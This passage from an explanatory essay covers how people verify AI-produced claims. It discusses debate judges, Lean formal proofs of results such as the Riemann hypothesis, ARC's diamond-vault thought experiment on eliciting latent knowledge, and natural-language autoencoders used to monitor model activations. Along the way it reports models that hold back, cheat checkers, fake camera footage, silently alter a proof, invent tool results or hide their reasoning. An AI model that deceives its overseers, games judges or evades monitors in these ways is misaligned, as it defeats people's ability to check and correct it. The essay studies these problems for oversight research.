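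For this reason, they would keep the research model in a data centre with no outside connection. It would work on a question for perhaps twelve hours, send out a report and then be reset. They assume that every error remaining after training has the worst possible effect, as if the model had saved its mistakes for when the judge couldn't catch them. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind, mainly because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model isn't holding back and because good human judgment will be hard to get.

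The report gets an extra check before it leaves the data centre. A version of the model trained for this purpose debates the report several times, and the developers use it only if it passes every time. Repetition would catch a false report that had passed one debate by luck. But a report that exploited a systematic error of the judge would probably pass every debate, since the judge would make the same mistake each time.

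## Formal proofs and whether the proved statement means what was claimed

Models trained against a judge learn to win with an authoritative tone, invented quotations or a well-timed accusation. These tactics don't work on a program that checks formal proofs, because it only applies fixed logical rules to each step. It accepts a false statement only if the program has a fault. In practice, formal proof is therefore closer to sound than any method that relies on a person to judge each step. But someone still has to check that the proved statement is the one they care about.

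### A small program that checks every step

A *proof assistant* is software for writing mathematical arguments in a formal language and checking them. The proof assistant Lean has two main parts, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains. The larger part fills in routine steps and translates what a person or machine wrote into a very basic form. The smaller part, the *kernel*, checks this basic form step by step. If the larger part makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the result, so only the kernel has to be correct.

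Suppose a proof contains the statements "A implies B" and "A", and concludes "B". The kernel checks that the two As match and that the conclusion is the B from the first statement. It does the same check whether A is about prime numbers or fluids. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who checks that a company's accounts add up without knowing the business.

Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AIs with a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it. In Lean, an AI might cheat by leaving a gap in the proof or by adding the hard part as an axiom (a statement accepted without proof). But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list also shows whether the proof has a gap. Nearly all mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so anything else on the list is easy to spot.

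The kernel is a program and has had bugs, so programmers have written other versions of it in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through all of these checks. Levent Alpöge's Lean code has 17 million lines in 175,187 files and would fill about 350,000 pages at 50 lines to a page. According to ENTER.CO, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT documented that all the files compile and that the main theorems use only the three standard axioms. Malicious code hidden in the files could also have interfered with the checking, so the Lean community ran its checks on an export that contained only the proof, according to Mint. Mint also reports that two of the community's checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an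 incorrect proof. One of the independent kernels finished in 28 minutes.

### The one line that people had to read

None of these checks required anyone to follow the argument, but someone did have to read the theorem. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean": whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. Software can do most of the checking for the last three questions, but not for the first.

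For the Riemann hypothesis, it was unusually easy to check whether the proved statement meant what was claimed. The statement fits on one line, and Alpöge didn't write it. It was already in Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that Lean users share. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), published the year before the proof, describes the work behind that statement. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

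The line concerns the zeta function, which assigns a number to each complex number *s* except 1. The claim is that if zeta of *s* is zero, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns zeta a value there by convention. The exclusion may look suspicious, and a reader has to know enough about both zeta and Lean to see that it doesn't change the meaning.

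The line is short because zeta is defined elsewhere in the library. If that definition were subtly wrong, the kernel would have accepted a theorem about some other function. One reason to trust the definition is that Loeffler and Stoll used the same theory to prove a theorem of Dirichlet's from 1837, which implies that infinitely many primes end in 7. A faulty definition would probably have obstructed that proof.

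### A valid proof of a slightly different theorem

When people say that a computer has verified a proof, they may mean several things. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three questions:

- Does every step follow from the ones before it? The kernel answers this.
- Does the formal statement, with all the definitions it uses, mean the same as the informal claim? This is the question of fidelity, and someone who knows both the mathematics and the formal language has to judge it.
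- Is the result new, and does it matter? Mathematicians usually settle this over time.

Their clearest example of a failure of fidelity comes from the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the one greengrocers use to stack oranges. That arrangement fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof in 1998, but after four years its twelve referees said only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led Flyspeck, a project that took from 2003 to 2014 to produce a formal proof.

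Infinite space is awkward to formalise, so the project worked with a region of radius *r*. The balls fill at most π/√18 + *c*/*r* of it, where *c* is a constant, and the extra term shrinks as the region grows. In 2017 a mathematician named Scharf noticed a discrepancy in where the constant comes from:

- *Proved*: for every packing there is a constant *c* such that the limit holds for every *r*.
- *Intended*: there is a constant *c* such that the limit holds for every packing and every *r*.

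The difference is like that between "one key opens every lock" and "every lock has a key". Suppose *r* is 1,000. If a single constant of 10 works for every packing, no packing can fill more than 75.05% of the region. But if each packing has its own constant, one packing's constant might be 1,000, and its limit would be 174%, which rules out nothing.

The slip doesn't affect the traditional conjecture, because for any one packing the extra term still shrinks to zero as the region grows. But someone who needed a bound for containers of a fixed size would be relying on a theorem that the kernel hadn't checked. Kallel and El Louadi note that the people who made the slip were neither rushed nor careless.

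Other mismatches make a theorem empty. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such prime exists to contradict it. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026) cites an audit of five widely used collections of formal problems. The audit produced 4,833 findings, including false statements and empty theorems, all of which had passed machine checks.

The formal statement may also be accurate but cover less than the announcement. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers about "exotic" four-dimensional spheres, which have the same topology as the ordinary sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that such a sphere exists. One is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the papers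 also claim that there are infinitely many.

The disagreement is sharper over OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI said the result included part of a Millennium Prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit argues that the released Lean code proves only "weak existence", which the official description of the problem specifically excludes. Rerunning Lean's kernel couldn't settle this, because Woit's objection is about what the prize problem requires.

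### Why the last judgment is a human one

The philosopher James Fetzer published *Program Verification: The Very Idea* in 1988. His subject was computer programs. A proof can show that a program meets a formal specification, he argued, but it can't show that a physical machine running the program will behave as intended. Kallel and El Louadi apply the argument to mathematics:

1. A formal proof establishes relations between formal objects, such as that one formula follows from others.
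2. An informal claim is not a formal object. Its meaning depends on papers, lectures, examples and the way specialists use words.
3. To check mechanically that a formal statement *S* matches an informal claim *Q*, someone must therefore first write a formal version of *Q*. Call it *S*′.
4. A kernel may confirm that *S* and *S*′ are equivalent. But someone still has to determine whether *S*′ matches *Q*, which is the original problem again.
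5. Writing further versions only repeats the problem, so the process has to end with a person judging, without a formal proof, that some formal statement means what the claim means.

The argument seems sound, but it doesn't show that the final judgment is hard. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2, and anyone who can read a little Lean can tell whether a line of code means the same thing.

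The third premise also assumes that a mechanical check has to be a formal derivation, but a language model can compare a formal statement with an English one without deriving anything. Kallel and El Louadi say that no tool can make the final judgment, but their argument shows only that no tool can *prove* the match. A model's answer may well be right. However, there is no guaranteed limit on how often such answers are wrong, so a judge who relies on them gives up the main advantage of a formal proof.

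*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because the prose is ambiguous. The result rules out a method that succeeds on every text, but a person or a machine could still translate a particular text correctly.

### Making the judgment smaller and safer

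If a person has to make the final judgment, mathematicians can at least make that judgment easier and less prone to error, for example by using shared definitions. Thousands of people build on Mathlib, so a wrong definition there tends to cause problems for someone. A reader who trusts Mathlib's definition of zeta only has to judge the one line. That reader still relies on other people's judgments, but they made those judgments before anyone knew what Alpöge would prove.

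Two people can also formalise the same claim independently and let a kernel check that their versions are equivalent. A mistake then survives only if both made it. Machines can increasingly do the comparison. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that AI models translated into Lean 97% of 1,276 statements from a textbook written for another proof assistant, with machine-checked proofs that the translations were correct. But two copies of the same model might misread a claim in the same way, just as model judges from the same family share weaknesses.

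*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a less formal variant. One model translates the Lean statement back into literal English, with instructions to preserve any errors. An independent model then compares the translation with the original claim and lists differences, such as a missing condition. The list can show a person which parts to check.

Mathematicians can also test a definition by proving things that should follow from it. If a definition of a prime number accidentally includes 1, an attempt to prove that 1 isn't prime will fail and expose the mistake. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Sutherland checked whether Alpöge's theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. As with software tests, passing these tests makes a mistake less likely but can't rule out one that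 none of them covers.

Finally, the statement can go in a separate file from the proof. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, takes a "challenge" file that states the theorem without proof and a "solution" file in which the prover restates and proves it. It checks that the two statements match and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. According to its documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, this assumes that the prover controls only the solution file. The judge decides in advance what has to be shown, as the conference organiser did by fixing the list of requirements before the review began.

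Anthropic worked in a similar way when Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026. People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Over eleven days, a team of Claude agents wrote and proved all the intermediate statements and checked one another's work. If an agent misdescribed an intermediate result, the final theorem would still be true, because the kernel had checked that it follows. So a person has to judge only the final statement and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is.

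### Ten proofs and 218 definitions

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the release included 249 pages of manuscripts and a complete Lean proof of every result. OpenAI put the statements in separate files and set up Comparator with a second kernel. Kallel and El Louadi measured how much a person would have to read.

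The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes. At 3,000 characters to a page, that is about 7,200 pages of proof and 19 pages of statements. The statement for the Connes rigidity conjecture is 223 lines long, and a suitably qualified reader could read it in an afternoon.

But those few pages contain 218 definitions written for the purpose, which support 38 theorems. The reader has to compare each definition with the standard meaning of the term. The number varies a lot between results:

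- Two of the results, one on Ramsey numbers and one on groups, need three definitions each.
- The Connes statement has 22.
- The statement about the closest vector problem, which is important for some modern cryptography, has 40. It defines its own Turing machines and its own version of NP.
- The statement about spherical codes has 60.

Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that the total is only a rough guide to the difficulty, because some definitions are trivial and others take a specialist to assess. They recommend using Mathlib's definitions where these exist, but don't count how many of the 218 this would have removed.

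OpenAI's records list the release as "agent-reviewed", which means that a machine did the recorded review of the statements. A person may also have read them, but outsiders had no named expert to rely on.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can build a larger structure from any group, called its von Neumann algebra. Different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. Around 1980, Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens if a group meets two conditions, called ICC and property (T).

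The conjugates of an operation *g* are the results of undoing some operation *h*, doing *g*, and then doing *h* again. A group is ICC, short for "infinite conjugacy classes", if every operation in it except "do nothing" has infinitely many conjugates. If an operation other than "do nothing" can be done before or after any other with the same result, its only conjugate is itself, so a group that contains one isn't ICC. Property (T) is a more technical kind of rigidity.

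OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by constructing different groups with the same algebra. Within a day, a paper under the name J. L. Nielsen called the disproof invalid. As 梦晨 describes it, Nielsen went through OpenAI's 37,000 lines of Lean and concluded that one of the groups met neither condition. Nielsen suggested that the Lean definition of property (T) might differ from the standard one, or that the group in the code might not be the one in the written explanation. According to the abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, Nielsen wrote both objections in Lean, and they too compiled without errors.

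So Lean had accepted proofs from both sides. Unless Lean has a fault, it can't accept two theorems that contradict each other, so the proofs must have been about different groups or different definitions. Running the kernel again couldn't show which proof was about the groups Connes meant.

Kallel and El Louadi report that a mathematician at OpenAI soon rebutted the critique and that others found an apparent error in its group theory. The critique's text looked machine-written, and the institution it named seemed to exist only as a website. Some people settled the question for themselves by asking language models. By 28 August, Kallel and El Louadi had found no specialist who had read the 223 lines and said publicly what they mean.

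They think the dispute is especially hard to resolve because it concerns whether certain lemmas about ICC apply to the groups OpenAI used, which nobody can tell from the statement alone. This seems too pessimistic, because the formal statement includes ICC as an explicit condition, with the standard definition. If the properties in the statement are defined correctly, a theorem that groups with those properties exist disproves the conjecture, whichever groups the proof uses. Confusing two groups would make the written explanation wrong, but the theorem would still hold. A specialist has to check the definitions, which are all in the 223 lines. For example, one definition restricts the size of the spaces considered in property (T), and a specialist would have to confirm that this makes no difference.

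The conjecture itself is false. Zhou (2026) disproved it with a different pair of groups in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, a paper written for people to read. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found most of the construction, and Zhou checked and rewrote the argument. Anthropic has published another counterexample in *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*. Weisstein's entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, lists the conjecture as disproved by OpenAI. Nielsen's conclusion that it remains open is therefore wrong.

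A separate counterexample doesn't show that OpenAI's 223 lines are faithful. But Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups, treats them as meeting both conditions, and explains in a few sentences why they differ. One contains an operation that must be repeated four times to return everything to its starting point, and the other has no such operation. A reader can learn more from this explanation than from running the kernel again.

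Zhou's paper also bears on whether the result matters. Specialists already considered the original conjecture too broad and had formulated a narrower one about the groups that inspired it. These counterexamples do not disprove the narrower conjecture.

### A proof rewritten for readers

Three months earlier, another result from OpenAI caused no such dispute. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians expected the best arrangements to be scaled grids, for which the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had found arrangements with more pairs than the grids, by a factor that grows as a small fractional power of *n*.

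On the same day, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin published what they called a "digested, human-verified version" of the argument. They traced its main ideas to earlier work by other mathematicians. Sawin later worked out an explicit figure for the improvement. Gowers said he would recommend the result to a leading journal.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that the two cases show a general shift in which machines can now produce certified claims cheaply, but the number of people who can judge what the claims mean stays the same. OpenAI reported less than $2,000 of computing per problem in August. If the specialists in a field can spare 100 hours a month and each statement takes 20 hours to judge, they can judge five a month, however many the machines produce.

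Two cases from one company are weak evidence for a general rule. Five experts had presumably seen the May proof before its announcement, since they could hardly have understood it in the hours afterward. OpenAI might have avoided much of the August dispute by asking one specialist in von Neumann algebras to read 223 lines first.

A version for readers also has to describe the proof that the computer checked. Bastounis and colleagues show how easily the written proof and the checked one can differ. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). At *x* = 0, the wrong factorization gives −1, but the expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model corrected the error without saying so and returned a valid proof. Someone who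 saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the written proof was right.

They found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids flow. In one place the paper limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and uses a different calculation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the work, thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right, the theorem is true, but people who study the paper to learn why are reading an argument that Lean has not checked.

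### Accepting a proof that nobody understands

Philosophers began to argue about computer-assisted proofs after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The computer went through more cases than anyone could check by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof had always been something mathematicians could survey, meaning go through from beginning to end. He concluded that if the four-colour theorem counted as proved, the idea of proof had changed, and mathematics now relied partly on a kind of experiment with a machine.

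Tymoczko imagined a community of mathematicians with one genius, Simon, whose proofs became too long for the others to follow. They eventually accepted "Simon says" as a reason to believe a theorem. Tymoczko asked how trusting a computer differs from trusting Simon.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is a way to find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one, so people who check a long proof by computer have changed how they check proofs but not what they mean by proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that traditional mathematics relies on experience too, since anyone who does a long calculation on paper trusts their memory and handwriting.

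The comparison with Simon, who offers only a record of having been right before, fits a language model that simply announces a result. It fits a kernel much less well, because anyone can read the kernel's code, rewrite it in another language and test whether it rejects false proofs.

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) starts from a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or vouched for all of it. Hardwig concluded that a person can rationally believe something because they have good reason to think that other people have good reasons for it. In his view, either a person can know things without having the evidence, or some knowledge belongs only to groups. In 2001 Alvin Goldman argued that such trust need not be blind, because a layperson can compare experts' track records, look for conflicts of interest and see whether independent experts agree.

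People who accept the Riemann hypothesis on the word of the Lean community can do much of this, since several independent kernels agreed and dozens of people repeated the work. But Hardwig's physicists had all the reasons between them. Alpöge said that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and Litt said that no human yet understood the proof. So at first, even the group as a whole had reasons to believe that a proof existed but did not understand how it worked.

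In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes reliable because people read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. They thought nobody should believe long mechanical verifications, because these are unreadable and so never go through this process.

They underestimated machine checking and perhaps overestimated readers. A formal proof settled the Kepler conjecture after twelve expert referees had failed to do so in four years. The social process continues, but it now applies to the kernels and the library. Many people read them, use them and try to break them, and every new proof benefits from that scrutiny.

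Someone who read a proof line by line to check for errors also had to understand what it was about, and would probably notice if the theorem's statement was odd. Kallel and El Louadi point out that machine checking removes this incidental check on whether the theorem means what was claimed, so reading the statement deliberately matters more than it used to.

Readers also learned methods they could use elsewhere. People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller showed that a fast test for prime numbers is always correct if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, and Alpöge's proof covers the version of the hypothesis that the test needs. But someone who wants to adapt the proof to a related problem has to know which ideas make it work, and the kernel's acceptance doesn't show which ones they are.

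This loss may be temporary. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has already drafted a guide to the methods in Alpöge's proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its $1 million prize for a solution. Its president told the BBC that these rules predate AI and that the institute hadn't yet decided whether to award the prize.

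## Claims that rest on concepts the judge lacks

A person can tell whether a line of Lean means the same as Fermat's Last Theorem because they already know what the theorem is about. But a machine that learns from data may come to rely on concepts no person has, and then a person has nothing to compare its claim with. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They ask how developers could train a model to report facts it has worked out but people can't see for themselves.

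### The guarded diamond

In one example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault, operating locks, sensors and motors in ways too complicated for the owner to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video the owner would rate highly.

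The owner prefers videos in which the diamond appears to stay on its pedestal. But a plan could also produce such a video by letting a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The owner would rate this video the same as one of the real diamond, so the search could end with this plan or one that protects the diamond. More cameras would help, but a more elaborate plan might fake their footage too.

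The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict so accurately what the camera shows afterwards. So it has the information that the diamond is gone. If the owner could ask whether the diamond is still there and get a truthful answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

Developers could therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. They would train it on simple cases in which people can be sure what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully when people can't follow what is going on. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training can't tell apart:

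- The *direct translator* looks up the answer in the predictor's own picture of the world and puts it into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and says whether that is inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

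People label all the training cases correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. They differ only when the diamond is gone but the video looks normal. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is there. If people mislabelled even a few training cases, the human simulator would score higher, because it reproduces their mistakes. Yet the human simulator would be useless as a safeguard, because it would give a good report on any plan that fools people.

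### Two remedies and their counterexamples

ARC's method is a kind of game in which one player proposes a way to train the reporter, and the other describes a possible situation where that training would produce a bad reporter. The situation doesn't have to be likely, because ARC wants a training method that works however capable the models become. A counterexample therefore shows that a proposal isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still do so in practice.

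One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the examples truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. In training, a reporter that imitates the observer gets this example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

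The counterexample is a reporter that reasons like a tireless observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. It does as well in training as the direct translator, but it still uses only concepts that people have. Suppose the AI system later finds a plan that corrupts the memory of the camera's computer through a property of transistors unknown to people, under conditions that look harmless. The reporter will then report that the diamond is safe.

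Another proposal is to have AI assistants, perhaps trained through debate, speed up science until people understand transistors as well as the predictor does. Christiano and colleagues find a counterexample even when they assume that debate works as well as its designers hope. Discovering something by training a network to make predictions may take far fewer resources than any process that also explains it. For example, training a model to predict the shapes of proteins might take far less compute than training one that can explain why each protein folds as it does.

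ARC wants a method that costs only slightly more than training the predictor alone. The assistants might never discover the fact about transistors on that budget. A reporter that reasons with the best understanding people could acquire within the budget would then pass every test and still miss the theft.

Debate has the same limit. If no feasible series of human judgments leads to the fact about transistors, a debate can satisfy its theorem and still leave the judge wrong about the diamond.

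### Judging the assumptions instead of the answers

In *imitative generalization*, a machine writes background assumptions, and people judge them and then use them to answer the questions themselves. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photos is on snow, but some of the new photos show huskies on grass. An ordinary classifier might learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a photo mean "husky", which fits the labelled photos perfectly.

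The developers instead search for a text, *z*, that tells people how to label photos. It might say that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. The search looks for the text with the highest value of

log P(*z*) + the sum of log P(*label* | *photo*, *z*) over all the labelled photos.

The first term measures how plausible people find the text on its own. The second measures how likely someone following the text is to choose the correct labels. People can't rate every candidate, so models learn to imitate their ratings. If the snow rule and the description of a husky fit the labelled photos equally well, the description scores higher because people find it more plausible. They then use it to label the huskies on grass.

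Enough labeled photos can outweigh people's sense of what is plausible, though. Suppose people find the description a thousand times as plausible as the snow rule, but the snow rule gives each correct label a probability of 95% and the description only 90%. After 128 photos, the snow rule scores higher on plausibility and fit combined.

A bigger difficulty is that writing down everything a vision model has learned would take an enormous text, which may be more than people can read. Barnes hopes that debate or a similar method could help people find the parts they need. But some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. People learn to recognise a dog breed more easily from examples than from a description. Pictures could make up for this with dogs, because people are good at seeing, but it is much less clear what would help someone follow instructions about how proteins fold.

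Barnes also imagines a blind person who has to label the photos. Written instructions would have to take them through calculations on individual pixels. With a neural network whose parts were labelled "floppy ears", "tail" and "fluffy coat", they would only have to combine the outputs of a few parts. So *z* could be a network with written annotations. But the annotations would have to be true, and a snow detector labelled "husky" would fit the original photos as well as a real husky detector. A person could notice that ears, coat and tail contributed nothing to that label and reject it, but only if they understood the network well enough.

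ARC's counterexample applies even if people can overcome all these difficulties. The account of the world that predicts best might replace people's concepts instead of adding to them, and contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People could use such an account to predict the video, but not to say where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues think the right correspondence between the account and people's concepts might be obvious once someone had found it, but they don't know how to describe, for every possible account, how people would recognise it.

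Later proposals try to do without that correspondence. One idea in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of imagined worlds with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one world but not the other. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, so developers would reward reporters whose answers differ. But the answers could differ because of some other hidden fact, or they could be reversed. The center's follow-up proposal, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, would flag predictions that the model reached in an unusual way. A judge could respond to a flag without knowing the concept behind it, but would still have to find out whether the cause was a theft or something harmless.

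### Missing information and unusable information

A judge may fail because the representation leaves something out, or because it contains everything in a form the judge can't use. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) defines two terms that separate these cases. Two representations are *informationally equivalent* if you can infer everything in each from the other. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, anything that is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other.

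How easy a representation is to read depends on the reader as well as the page. Anyone can see the empty squares on a chessboard, but an expert also sees an open file, a line of empty squares running towards the opponent's side. Larkin and Simon divide a reader's work into searching for the relevant facts, recognising them, and drawing a conclusion. They argue that diagrams help mostly with the first two, since facts that belong together often appear in the same place.

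The attack on the vault's camera shows how these definitions apply. Memory chips have a real weakness called Rowhammer, in which reading one row of memory many times in quick succession can change bits in neighboring rows. Suppose the plan reads rows 500 and 502 a million times each. This changes the bit in row 501 that determines which picture the camera's computer displays, so the owner keeps seeing an old picture while the thief takes the diamond. Suppose also that the judge has never heard of Rowhammer, as hardly anyone had before researchers published it in 2014.

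The video lacks the information the judge needs, because it is the same whether or not the diamond is there. A judge who relies on it alone and accepts 95% of genuine videos will also accept 95% of faked ones. No amount of intelligence or training would help this judge, nor would a debate in which both sides could cite only the video.

A complete log of the computer's memory reads contains the attack, but it lists the reads in order of time, and each of the two million lines that matter looks harmless. If the machine instead draws a map of the chip that shows how often the plan reads each row, rows 500 and 502 stand out at once as dark stripes, with row 501 between them. The map spares the judge from having to search for the pattern and recognise it, but the judge still can't conclude anything from two dark stripes. Larkin and Simon make the same point in discussing professors' complaints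 that physics students refuse to draw diagrams. A diagram is of little use to students who don't know how to make inferences from it.

The machine could tell the judge the missing rule, that heavy reading can change neighbouring rows. The judge can test this without the machine's influence by buying a chip of the same kind, reading two rows a million times and checking whether the row between them changes. They can then look up what row 501 holds and what happens to the display when that row changes.

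A judge who lacks a concept can still verify a claim that depends on it if the concept leads to a few observations that the judge can make independently. In ARC's hardest cases, the concept does not lead to such observations, either because the explanation would take decades to learn or because the machine's model of the world contains nothing like a chip or a row.

### Translating a model's activity into words

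If developers could turn a model's activations into reliable text, they would have something close to a direct translator. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more attention to tools that inspect activations because reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems than before. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

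The leading tool is the natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes an activation and another rebuilds it from the description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model had treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers confirmed their findings by other methods, such as changing the prompt.

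Training rewards the pair of models for rebuilding the activation accurately, not for describing it truthfully. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) identifies two ways a false description can still produce an accurate reconstruction. The description may get the general topic right, so that a wrong detail has little effect on the rebuilt numbers. Or the two models may develop a private code, in which the second model has learned to read a false phrase as something else. In an artificial setting where the researchers knew every fact, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

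A description can also identify an activation without saying much about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple classifiers applied directly to the activations sorted them into categories better than the tool that wrote the descriptions. Chalnev concluded that the high score mostly confirmed that the round trip from activation to description and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

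According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both models first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each activation. The descriptions therefore start out as summaries of what the audited model has read, while an auditor wants to know how the model interpreted it.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests for this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

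- *Unreported knowledge.* The model had to say when a book was written, how old a blogger was, or what an essay writer's native language was. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions had brought out information that the model didn't use when asked directly.
- *The cause of a mistake.* The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If it got the last question wrong, the researchers tested whether a description showed that the mark was to blame. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes to the method raised them.
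- *Made-up results.* The model had to look something up with a broken tool, and sometimes invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as false. The scores varied too much between training runs for the researchers to compare versions of the tool.

The descriptions often contained false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these with a short final stage of training, in which a judge model rewarded claims that it could confirm from the text and penalised those it could refute. When they extended this stage, the descriptions became vague and hedged, a mild form of judge hacking in which the model avoids mistakes by claiming little. Longer training on reconstruction kept making the rebuilt activations more accurate, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period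 and about how the model had solved mathematics problems.

None of these tests gives an error rate for claims about a model's reasoning in general. More encouragingly, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that a translator trained for one model could be reused on lightly retrained versions of it. Reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest of the four models they tested.

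Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses monitors based on translation tools, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The test results are consistent with this assessment. A false alarm takes up some of an investigator's time, but people who relied on a monitor alone would also need to trust it when it raised no alarm. A description is more useful as a lead, which investigators can follow up with evidence that doesn't depend on the translator.

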